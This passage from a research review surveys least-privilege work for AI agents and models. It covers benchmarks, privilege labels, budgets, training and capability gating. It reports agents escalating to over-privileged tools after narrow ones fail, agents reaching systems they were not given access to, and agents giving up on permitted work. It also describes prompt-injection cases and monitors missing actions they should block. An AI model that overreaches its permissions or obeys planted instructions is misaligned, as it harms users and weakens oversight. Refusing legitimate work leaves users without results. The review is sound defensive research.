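Failures made agents more likely to choose a broad tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 picked one as its first choice in only 5 tasks, after trying one narrow tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Those 53 tasks account for its overall rate of 9.7%. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated errors make the agent less confident in the narrow tools, which is plausible but goes beyond what they measured.

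How often agents used broad tools also depended on the kind of privilege the tools gave. Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, used them in 45.7% of the tasks where the broad tools skipped a safety check, but in only 13.1% of the tasks where they affected more users or systems than necessary.

These rates don't measure how often agents overreach in real work. The tools were simulated, and every narrow tool was certain to fail once. Real tasks also seldom offer six tools that do the job equally well. A broad tool may do in one step what takes a narrow one twenty, and a user in a hurry might well prefer it. Because all six tools were sufficient, Yang and colleagues could be sure that no task required a broad one, but this also removed the most common good reason to choose one. Developers have since released successors to several of the models.

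*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, some of them newer, without making any tool fail. The models first had to choose one of twenty skills for each request, and the broader skills often covered the same work as the narrower ones. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 52.7% for GPT-5.4, mostly because the models chose skills with too much privilege. Models failed on 3.3% to 16.7% of requests that made the necessary access fairly explicit, but on 75.3% to 87.3% of those that hinted at a broader scope than the user needed.

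In a second test, the models received a skill with its written limits and had to choose tools for a request. They failed on 45.2% to 66.6% of requests. These rates are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues counted any tool outside the smallest sufficient set as over-privilege, even if it could only read data. By their definitions, Claude Opus 4.7 chose too little privilege in 26.5% of its answers, since those answers were not correct, too broad or empty. This contradicts their claim that models fail towards more privilege and never towards less.

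### Telling the agent which tools are powerful

The simplest remedy is to tell the agent to limit its privileges. Yang and colleagues instructed it to use the tool with the fewest permissions, avoid elevated privileges unless the task requires them, and retry at the same privilege level after a failure. They found that the instruction helped, but less once failures accumulated.

An agent that wants to follow this instruction still has to work out which tools are powerful. In October 2026, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tried telling it. They ran all 544 ToolPrivBench tasks on eight models and added a label to the end of each tool's description, such as:

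`[Privilege: write, cost 3/10]`

`[Privilege: administer, cost 8/10]`

A language model drafted the labels for all 3,264 tools without being shown which ones counted as broad in the benchmark. A person who independently labelled 150 of the tools agreed with the model's choice of "read", "write" or "administer" in 82% of cases. The labels only gave the agent information, which it could ignore.

The table gives the over-privileged tool use rate under four conditions:

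| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56.6% | 40.6% | 29.8% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 63.4% | 48.0% | 21.3% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.9% | 3.9% | 7.9% | 2.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

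The effect came from the labels' content. When Parkinson and colleagues instead used notes of the same length about each tool's response time, no model's rate fell significantly, and DeepSeek's rose by 12.1 percentage points.

On these figures, an instruction and a label nearly solve the problem. But the rate doesn't count a broad tool that the agent calls after every narrow tool has failed once, even though a second call to any of them would have worked. Qwen3.5-397B's attempts to publish an article illustrate the gap:

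| Condition | What the agent did | Counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | one narrow tool failed, then it used a broad one | yes |
| Labels | all three narrow tools failed, then it used the same broad one | no |
| Both | one narrow tool failed, and it tried that tool again | no broad tool used |

With labels alone, agents often tried narrow tools more often but ended up with the same excess privilege. Without any help, Kimi K2.5 had a rate of 18.0%, but it used a broad tool at some point in 87.3% of tasks. On four of the models, labels alone changed the share of tasks completed without a broad tool by less than three percentage points.

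Labels and the instruction together did better, probably because the instruction also advises the agent to retry. For Qwen3.5-397B, the share of tasks completed without a broad tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. The share rose for seven of the eight models, but stayed below a third for five of them even under the best condition.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a low rate, but it also completed only 19.9% of tasks without help. It usually tried each narrow tool once, received three errors, and reported the failure to the user, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the more powerful tools. This is safe, but it leaves the user without a result when a second attempt would have succeeded. With the instruction, Claude completed 32.0% of tasks.

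The same model can also score very differently in different studies. Yang and colleagues reported 55.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, while Parkinson and colleagues found 12.9% with the same tasks and basic prompt. In the second study, Llama often called tools that didn't exist after its first error. With labels, it did so more often, and the share of tasks it completed fell from 82.0% to 45.2%.

Tool failures account for most of the overreach, at least on the two smaller Qwen models. When every tool worked the first time, these models used a broad one in only 8.1% and 6.1% of tasks. A developer could therefore avoid many escalations by having ordinary software retry a failed call before reporting the failure to the agent, though the study did not test this.

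These labels scored every broad tool in a task higher than every narrow one. Real labels would be less clear. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. About 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the company's interface to its office services, had more than one minimal choice, and the choices always allowed different operations. For Google's services the share was 3.2%. Microsoft's own scale assigns the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses where a service accepts requests) and one that reaches 355, so a label based on that scale would not help an agent choose between them.

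### Putting a price on privilege

The labels were a test of part of a larger proposal. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, also from October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues suggest charging the agent for extra permissions for as long as it holds them. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, within limits its owner sets. A separate service issues the permissions, deducts their cost from a budget that refills over time, and takes back everything borrowed if the budget runs out. The agent sees each option's price in advance and can return a permission early to stop the charge.

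The cost per minute is

*ρ* = *s* × (*h*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + …)

with one term for each permission the agent has borrowed. The weight *w* is the permission's power: 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and increases if the agent has recently made other requests. The multiplier *s* increases as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. Under Meta's Rule of Two, for example, it is 1.5 if the session has one of the three risky properties and 3 if it has two. The service refuses any request that would add the third, whatever the agent is willing to pay.

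Suppose a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public issues, which strangers may have written, so *s* is 1.5.

1. It borrows permission to read the code, at 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute, and looks for the fault for six minutes. This costs 9 units.
2. It then borrows permission to write. Writing to a public repository is the second risky property, so *s* becomes 3. The recent request raises *h* for the new permission to about 1.22, and the total is 3 × (1 + 1.22 × 3), or about 14 units a minute.
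3. It finishes the repair in six minutes, at a cost of 84 units, and returns both permissions.

The job uses 93 units. An agent that borrowed both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes would use 12 units a minute, or 240 in total. Most of the reduction comes from returning the permissions early, since holding both for only the 12 minutes of work would use 144 units. Borrowing them one at a time removes the other 51.

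In a second example, a planted instruction tells the agent to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent borrows access to one private repository after another, and the rate charged against its budget climbs from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. After eight repositories, the agent doesn't have enough budget left for a ninth, and the service sends its owner a single request covering the rest. The ban on the forbidden combination prevents publication, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read and for how long.

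Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers to illustrate the model and did not run it with a real agent. They also note that agents lack the fear of an audit that makes people conserve a budget. Their central open question was whether agents respond to prices. The experiment with labels partly answers it. The labels included a cost, and most models acted on it, though often only by putting off the expensive tool. The experiment had no budget that could run out, so the effect of a price the agent actually has to pay remains unknown.

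The service can also charge only for access that it issues, and not for a key that the agent finds in a file.

### Training restraint

Developers can also train a model to avoid broad tools when narrow ones will do. Yang and colleagues first trained three small Qwen models on 1,994 examples of good behaviour, such as comparing the tools' permissions and retrying after a temporary error. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and a program scores the results. A model earned 1 point for finishing a task with only narrow tools, earned 0.3 points for using a broad tool after trying every narrow one, and lost 1 point for using a broad tool sooner.

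Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged tool use fell from 64.9% to 27.0%. The other two models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. Scores on general tests fell by about 4% at most, so lost ability alone does not explain the lower rates.

None of the training tasks appeared in the test, but in both training and the test, a narrow tool fails once and then works. The models may partly have learned that pattern rather than a general preference for less privilege.

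Another group's results support this suspicion. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on 1,500 tasks they had created, which involved a command line and simulated services. They specified how much access each task required on six scales, including writing, running programs and reading secrets. The reward fell if the agent exceeded the required level on any scale, even when the environment blocked the attempt. On 500 new tasks of a similar kind, the share of runs that succeeded without exceeding these limits rose from 64.4% to 98.5%.

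On ToolPrivBench, however, the same training barely lowered the rate, from 45.2% to 45.0%. Tu and Tu then trained the model on 400 more tasks, half of them modelled on ToolPrivBench. The rate fell to 38.1%, or 26.7% when the model was also instructed to use less privilege. In these tests, the model's restraint carried over poorly to an unfamiliar setting until the researchers trained it on similar tasks.

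Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop it from using more privilege than it needs. Yang and colleagues tested two models before and after such training. Both refused far more harmful requests afterwards, but the rate at which they used over-privileged tools fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one model and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. This makes sense because a request to enrol a student isn't harmful, so learning to spot harmful requests doesn't teach a model to choose a less privileged tool for it.

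### What developers ask of their models

Developers also publish norms for how their models should behave. In the constitution for Claude that it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model not to seek power in unauthorised ways. When Claude meets an obstacle in a long task, such as a refused permission, it should be wary of talking itself into believing that a safeguard doesn't apply, and should report that it can't do the task rather than get round the safeguard. In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI rules out accumulating credentials, data or computing power as a goal in itself. It also expects a model to keep to an agreed scope, which can limit the access the model gains while working.

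A ban on gathering credentials for their own sake doesn't cover an agent that turns to an administrator's tool just to finish a task after the ordinary tool returns an error. Anthropic's passage on obstacles is closer to what ToolPrivBench tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tends to stop and report a failure, which fits that passage well, though the test can't show that the passage's norm caused the behavior.

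In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating reached systems at the company Hugging Face that they had not been given access to. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as evidence that agents manipulate evaluations unprompted.

### Limits outside the model and restraint inside it

Li and colleagues conclude that enforcement has to be outside the model. In their second test, the models received the skill's limits in plain language and still chose tools beyond them.

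Tu and Tu agree that outside checks are needed but argue that a model should also learn to ask for less privilege, because the checks miss things. They cite an independent stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which the reviewing model missed up to 81% of the actions it should have blocked and did not review 36.8% of actions.

*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much unneeded access such controls leave open. In one task from AgentDojo, the benchmark used for Progent and CaMeL, a user asks an agent to read her landlord's notice and adjust her rent payment. The agent needs a tool that changes standing payments. The notice also contains a planted instruction to use the same tool to redirect her Spotify subscription payments to an attacker's account. If the agent ignores the instruction, the usual tests record a success, even if the control would have allowed the redirection.

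Sharma and colleagues therefore test the control on calls that the agent never made. They calculate the weighted share of unnecessary calls that the control allows, giving a harmless read a weight of 1 and an irreversible payment to a stranger a weight of 27. They also record how many necessary calls it allows.

Five controls, including Progent, CaMeL and auto mode, left widely different amounts of privilege open in tests. Two left almost the same amount open, but the share of ordinary tasks agents completed under them differed by 37 percentage points. Another left little open partly because it refused calls that the task entitled the agent to make. A company therefore can't assume that a control leaves little unneeded access just because it blocks attacks in a test or gets in the way of a lot of work.

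The case for restraint in the model is sound but limited, because the evidence for it comes from harmless tasks. In ToolPrivBench, nobody tried to persuade the agent that it needed the administrator's tool, as an attacker who can plant text in what the agent reads would. Restraint therefore mainly addresses the accidents and errors that Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind, while limits set outside the model also work against attackers.

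Even against accidents, a low rate of early broad-tool use may not be low enough. When GPT-5.2 had both the labels and the instruction, it never used a broad tool early in 544 tasks, but its true rate could still be as high as about 0.7%. A company might accept that rate for a tool that reads too many calendar entries, but not for one that can delete its database. A tool that can delete the database needs a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's choice.

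An agent's restraint matters most when no practical rule can separate necessary uses of a permission from unnecessary ones. For example, an agent asked to tidy a folder needs permission to delete files, but the user hasn't said which ones. If the folder contains old credentials, and the user neither keeps a backup nor approves each deletion, only the agent's restraint protects them.

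## Can the model itself be given less?

Permissions limit what an agent may do with its abilities, and training can make it choose narrower tools, but neither removes the abilities. A railway company may use the same model to answer questions about train times that a chemistry laboratory uses for its work, and the model can explain chemistry to the railway's customers too. Some researchers therefore treat the abilities themselves as privileges. On this view, a model answering a question about train times should be able to use only the abilities it needs to answer it.

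A developer who withholds an ability may leave it in one of three states. It is *absent* if the model never learned it or has really lost it. It is *unreachable* if it is still in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, but the model can't use it for the current request. It is *only refused* if the model could do the task but a filter or a trained habit stops it. The difference matters when a safeguard fails, because if a filter wrongly lets a request through, the model can use the whole of a refused ability.

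### Privilege as reachable computation

Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026) proposed least-privilege language models in *No More, No Less*. A language model produces each piece of text by putting its input through a long series of calculations, called a *forward pass*. The paper defines privilege as the set of calculations the model can reach during this pass. A control, *g*, sets how much privilege the model has. Raising *g* can add calculations to this set but never removes any, and at the highest value of *g* the model works as it originally did.

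Three components use this control:

- The *monitor* collects signals about a request, such as its text, the user's role or how uncertain the model is.
- The *allocator* turns those signals into a value of *g*.
- The *enforcer* restricts the model's calculations to that value, for this request only.

The goal is to use as little privilege as possible on average while keeping the model useful enough. If *x* is a request and *u*<sub>0</sub> is the score that the operator requires, the allocator should

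minimise the average of *g*(*x*), subject to an average score of at least *u*<sub>0</sub>.

This quantifies Saltzer and Schroeder's "necessary to complete the job". But both quantities are averages, so an allocator can meet the target while failing some requests completely.

### How the control works

Much of a forward pass consists of multiplying lists of numbers by matrices, which are grids of weights. Rauba and colleagues replace a matrix *W* with a product *BA* of two others. At setting *g*, the model uses only the first *g* columns of *B* and the first *g* rows of *A*:

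*W*(*g*) = *b*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>g</sub>*a*<sub>g</sub>

where *b*<sub>i</sub> is a column of *B* and *a*<sub>i</sub> is a row of *A*. Here is an invented example with two of each:

```
B = | 1  0 |      A = | 3  1 |
    | 2  1 |          | 0  2 |
```

With *g* = 1, only the first column and the first row count:

```
W(1) = | 1 | × | 3  1 | = | 3  1 |
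       | 2 |              | 6  2 |
```

With *g* = 2, the second column and row add their product, which restores the full matrix:

```
W(2) = | 3  1 | + | 0 | × | 0  2 | = | 3  1 |
       | 6  2 |   | 1 |              | 6  4 |
```

At *g* = 1, the second number in the output is always twice the first, while *g* = 2 allows any pair of numbers. The restriction affects some inputs more than others. The input (1, 0) gives (3, 6) at both settings, but (1, −3) gives (0, −6) at the full setting and (0, 0) at the lower one, so the later parts of the model receive nothing. If chemistry questions depended mostly on the second column and history questions on the first, lowering *g* would damage chemistry and spare history. But abilities may not be divided this way, and Rauba and colleagues say that a given value of *g* needn't correspond to any particular ability.

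Cutting columns from an ordinary model ruins it, because it was trained with all of them in place. Rauba and colleagues therefore train the model further. At each step they run it once at the full setting and once at a random lower one, and adjust the weights to improve both results. They call the resulting model a *nested least-privilege network*. At most settings, it predicts ordinary text about as well as it does at the highest.

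### Small models and simple tasks

Rauba and colleagues first tested three small models, with 0.5 billion to about 1 billion parameters, on tasks whose difficulty they could control. The models had to decide whether a string of brackets balances, whether one string is longer than another, and whether a string contains a given pattern. The table shows accuracy and average *g* for Qwen2.5-0.5B, averaged over three target scores. In the last column, the allocator starts with a low *g* and raises it step by step while the model is too uncertain of its answer.

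| Task | Highest setting | Lowest setting | One fixed setting | Raised when uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced brackets | 99% at 896 | 92% at 56 | 93% at 75 | 94% at 73 |
| Length comparison | 99% at 896 | 71% at 56 | 92% at 485 | 90% at 223 |
| Contains pattern | 100% at 896 | 78% at 56 | 93% at 299 | 90% at 178 |

Adjusting *g* to each request clearly reduces the privilege used on the last two tasks, though hard cases require running the model several times. But uncertainty is a poor reason to grant access, because an allocator of this kind gives more privilege to harder questions, including those about dangerous subjects, regardless of who is asking. The proposal allows for signals such as the user's role, but the experiments didn't use any.

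A low setting doesn't always mean a weak model, either. Llama-3.2-1B still scored at least 96% on all three tasks with *g* at 128 out of 2,048, a 94% reduction in privilege by this measure.

In another experiment, Rauba and colleagues restricted separate parts of the model and tested it on exam questions in different subjects. Most restrictions had very little effect, but a few worsened performance in particular subjects. They then searched for combinations of restrictions, and report that they could suppress performance in chemistry, or in chemistry and biology together, without worsening it in the other subjects.

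The researchers also tested whether a low setting removes an ability or only hides it. They told the model Pythia-1B to refuse the bracket task and write a poem about the moon instead, and its answers fell to about chance. At high settings, a *probe* (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal numbers) could still find the right answer, so the instruction had only hidden the ability. At *g* = 64 and below, the probe failed too.

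This is good evidence that a deep enough cut removes something. But the cut applied to the whole model, and at those settings the model's ordinary accuracy had fallen too. The test doesn't cover the more useful case, in which the model loses its ability in chemistry but keeps everything else. Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that users might still recover suppressed abilities through prompts or further training, and that their mechanism alone doesn't guarantee safety.

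### Settings checked on new questions

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, used the same mechanism to give each principal a fixed profile of restrictions. Vanagas also worked on the first study. Their main model, Qwen3-1.7B, could be restricted at 84 places, with ten levels at each, giving 10<sup>84</sup> possible profiles. They measured a sample of single restrictions, combined the promising ones, and searched for profiles that would weaken hazardous knowledge without much harm to the rest.

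They searched with half of the test questions and saved the other half for a single final check. A search through thousands of profiles will always find some that look good on its own questions by luck. The profile chosen for biology had lowered the score on hazardous biology by 7.5 percentage points in the search, and by only 3.8 on the new questions. The table gives the changes on the new questions, in percentage points:

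| Profile chosen to weaken | Hazardous biology | Hazardous chemistry | Cybersecurity | Neighbouring school subjects | Unrelated school subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | −3.8 | −4.5 | −0.2 | −1.7 | −2.9 |
| Chemistry | −3.9 | −5.3 | −0.9 | −2.3 | −2.9 |
| Cybersecurity | −3.8 | −4.9 | +1.0 | −0.6 | +1.9 |
| Biology and chemistry combined | −6.8 | −6.9 | −1.5 | −2.9 | −6.0 |

These reductions are small and barely selective. The biology profile lowered the biology score from about 65% to 61%, on questions where guessing gives 25%. The cybersecurity profile lowered the biology score by the same amount and didn't lower the cybersecurity score. The final check had only about 200 chemistry questions, so chance could account for some of the differences. On a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, a profile chosen to weaken chemistry raised the chemistry score by about 4 points.

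Vanagas and colleagues found that the effects of restrictions accumulate. A principal under two restrictions gets the lower level at each place, and scores on hazardous subjects fell further on average. The effect on usefulness is less predictable. Suppose a model scores the right answer to a history question above the wrong one by a margin of 10, and each of two restrictions reduces that margin by 6. Either restriction alone leaves a margin of 4, so the model still answers correctly, but both together leave a margin of −2, and it answers wrongly. An operator can therefore test two profiles, find that neither does any harm, and still get a damaged model by combining them. In the study, the combined profile lowered scores in unrelated subjects such as philosophy and US history by 6 points.

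These results apply only to users who send requests to a model that someone else runs. Anyone who can change the weights can undo the restriction, so the method doesn't work for models that people download.

### Other ways to give less

Developers have several alternatives to a nested network. They differ in what happens to the ability and in what it takes to serve users with different needs.

| Method | State of the ability | Serving a user who needs something different |
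|---|---|---|
| Nested network at a low setting | unreachable, as far as the setting weakens it | change the setting |
| Leaving material out of training | absent, as far as the filter found the material | train another model |
| Removing the ability after training | meant to be absent, often only suppressed | make another copy of the model |
| Separate modules, switched off | unreachable, or absent from a copy without the module | switch a module on |
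| Different safeguards on one model | only refused | change the safeguards |

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies filtering training data to remove material that serves as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. The filter first compares each document with a list of suspicious terms, and a trained classifier then reviews the documents that match. Thorough filtering is hard because a modern training set contains at least hundreds of millions of documents, too many to check by hand.

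An ability that a model never learned is also harder to restore. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier results in which undoing a filter took orders of magnitude more computing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that a developer could teach a filtered model the missing material reasonably cheaply, though this would still be expensive for an adversary. A company could then offer approved researchers a version that includes the material without training a new model from scratch.

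Removing an ability after training, known as *unlearning*, is cheaper but much less reliable. The developer adjusts a finished model until it does badly on the unwanted subject. Researchers have repeatedly found that this suppresses the knowledge without erasing it, and that a little further training brings much of it back.

### Knowledge in separate modules

Filtering becomes expensive when users need different abilities, since each combination requires its own model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, cite least privilege as a reason to restrict abilities by user, and propose a way to get many combinations from a single training run. Their method, GRAM, works as follows:

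1. The developer sorts the training text into a general collection and a few special subjects, such as virology.
2. Each layer of the model gets a large shared part and one small module per subject.
3. When the model trains on virology, the virology module always learns from the text. The shared part learns from it only some of the time.
4. When the model trains on general text, the shared part learns. Now and then a random module is switched on as well, so that the shared part gets used to working with and without it.
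5. Once the model is in use, the operator switches on only the modules that a user is entitled to.

This resembles Saltzer's idea of giving the Multics billing programs a separate account file.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Four modules allow 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 combinations. GRAM came close to separately filtered models in both the knowledge it kept and the knowledge it lost, while training five filtered models took five times as much compute. An unlearned model recovered most of what it had lost after a small amount of further training on the missing subjects, whereas GRAM held up about as well as filtering.

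GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, as they would be in practice. Roland and colleagues scored each model by the fraction of its training an ordinary model would need to predict text on the subject equally well, so lower scores on a removed subject are better. When only half of the training text was labelled, models scored 0.85 on removed subjects with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. A filter treats unlabelled virology papers as general text, so the whole model learns from them. In GRAM, once the virology module has specialised, it seems to absorb most of what the model learns from those papers, though Roland and colleagues haven't confirmed this explanation.

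In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removal became more complete as the models grew. Even the largest is small compared with commercial models, and nobody knows whether the later training that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation. The scores measure how well a model predicts text, and a model that predicts cybersecurity papers badly may still be good at finding flaws in code if it has learned enough about code in general.

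### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI already offer different abilities to different users, mostly by changing the safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), certain requests to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry are sent to a weaker model. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

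Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes Fable as the same model as Mythos with guardrails around it, although the headline suggests that Fable lacks cyber capabilities. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a product page for a later version, likewise describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model.

The rerouting does resemble the arrangement that Rauba and colleagues proposed. Software examines the request, a rule sets how much ability to allow, and a weaker model enforces that limit. The stronger model never answers a request that the software recognises as dangerous, but it answers any other request with its full ability.

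Organisations apply for the stronger version through verification programmes, one for security teams and one for life scientists. In October 2026, Anthropic divided its security programme into three tiers so that a team can apply for the level that suits its work (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Approved teams get fewer automatic refusals. Individuals on paid plans can also apply, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), but users of the free plan can't. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety.

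OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits* reports that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model that refuses fewer security requests, to vetted members. Members can use it to analyse compiled software for flaws without the source code. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a strategy that the leading companies are converging on and that gives them a say in which defenders get the best tools.

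Three tiers match access to the work better than one, but a tier, like an office role, is still assigned to the user rather than the task. An approved team therefore has the same access when it writes the invoice as when it tests a bank's defences. An agent running on the team's account also has that access, as ambient authority.

Anthropic also offers a narrower form of access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their own code for flaws and suggests repairs. Like the Unix program for changing passwords, Claude Security gives users the results of a dangerous privilege without granting them the privilege.

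Safeguards also stop legitimate work. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that interruptions from Anthropic's safeguards had been a major complaint among developers. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it said the new safeguards would interrupt medical and biological questions 85% less often, and cybersecurity sessions roughly 60% less often for some users. Reductions that large suggest that the earlier safeguards blocked many harmless requests, unless the new ones let more dangerous requests through.

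### Abilities that overlap

The main objection to extending least privilege to the model itself is that a model's abilities may not be separable in the way files are. An administrator can withdraw access to the payroll without making the product list harder to read. Abilities may share the same weights, so removing one can weaken others. What the model has learned about other subjects may also be enough to rebuild the removed ability.

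Cybersecurity is probably the hardest case. Anthropic attributes an earlier model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning. If that is right, the model, Mythos Preview, may have no separate body of knowledge to remove, and removing the skill might make it worse at programming. Refusing the right requests is also difficult, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same analysis of the same program. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes making safeguards that are both strong and precise enough as a major challenge.

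The objection is weaker for specialised facts. A model can write good software without having read a paper on virology, and GRAM's results suggest that such subjects can be separated fairly well. But Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a wanted one when the two overlap substantially.

An agent may also be able to look up what its model never learned. If a company leaves virology out of the training data but gives the agent web search, the agent can still read about virology. Limits on the model therefore don't replace limits on its tools.

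### A theorem about learning only what is needed

*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that one version of the principle is impossible to follow. In the paper's setting, a user wants a service to perform a task on her data without learning anything else about her. She sends an encoding, *Z*, which is a set of numbers calculated from her data, *X*, rather than the data itself. The service uses *Z* to predict the answer to the task, *Y*.

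The service will learn the answer in any case, so Stadler and colleagues count only what the encoding reveals beyond it. An encoding satisfies least privilege at level *γ* if, for every attribute *S* of the user's data,

Pr[guessing *S* from *Z* and *Y*] ÷ Pr[guessing *S* from *Y* alone] ≤ 2<sup>*γ*</sup>

where Pr is the probability that the best possible guess is right. At *γ* = 0, the encoding reveals nothing beyond the answer. They measure its usefulness on the same scale:

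usefulness = log<sub>2</sub>( Pr[guessing *Y* from *Z*] ÷ Pr[guessing *Y* without *Z*] )

The theorem states that usefulness can't be greater than *γ* for any way of producing the encoding. It assumes that the data can take only finitely many values and that every answer has some chance, however small, of being correct for every input. The second assumption fits tasks where people disagree about the answer or label examples carelessly.

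Suppose the task is to tell whether a person in a photograph is smiling. Half the people are, so a guess without the encoding is right 50% of the time. With the encoding, the service is right 80% of the time. The usefulness is log<sub>2</sub>(0.8 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.68, so *γ* must be at least 0.68. The service can then guess some other attribute about 1.6 times as well from the encoding and the answer as from the answer alone.

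This is because a useful encoding has to record something like how far the corners of the mouth turn up. Two people whom everyone would label as smiling can differ in that, so the encoding reveals a fact about the face that the label doesn't. The theorem doesn't determine which attribute leaks. It could be a trivial detail of the mouth, or it could be the person's race, which earlier researchers inferred from an encoding made for recognising gender.

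The problem disappears when the input completely determines the answer. For example, if a user has to prove that she is over 18, her phone can calculate the answer from her date of birth and send only "yes", which is all the service needs.

The theorem applies directly to language models if a phone runs the first part of a model and sends the resulting numbers to a company's server. Those numbers will reveal more about the user's message than the task requires, as long as the task has uncertain answers and the numbers are at all useful.

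The theorem concerns what somebody can infer about an input, not what a model can do, so it doesn't apply directly to a model's abilities. It doesn't prove, for example, that removing a model's knowledge of chemistry must damage its knowledge of history. The theorem's definition also covers every possible attribute at once. Removing one named ability is a much easier task, which the theorem doesn't rule out, although the overlap between abilities may.

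Rauba and colleagues cite the result as a possible limit on their own proposal, and it is a useful warning by analogy. For most tasks worth doing, it is probably impossible to build a model that can do only that task, because whatever makes it good at one task will help with others. Removing a short list of dangerous abilities is more realistic, and this is what the filters and GRAM are meant to do.
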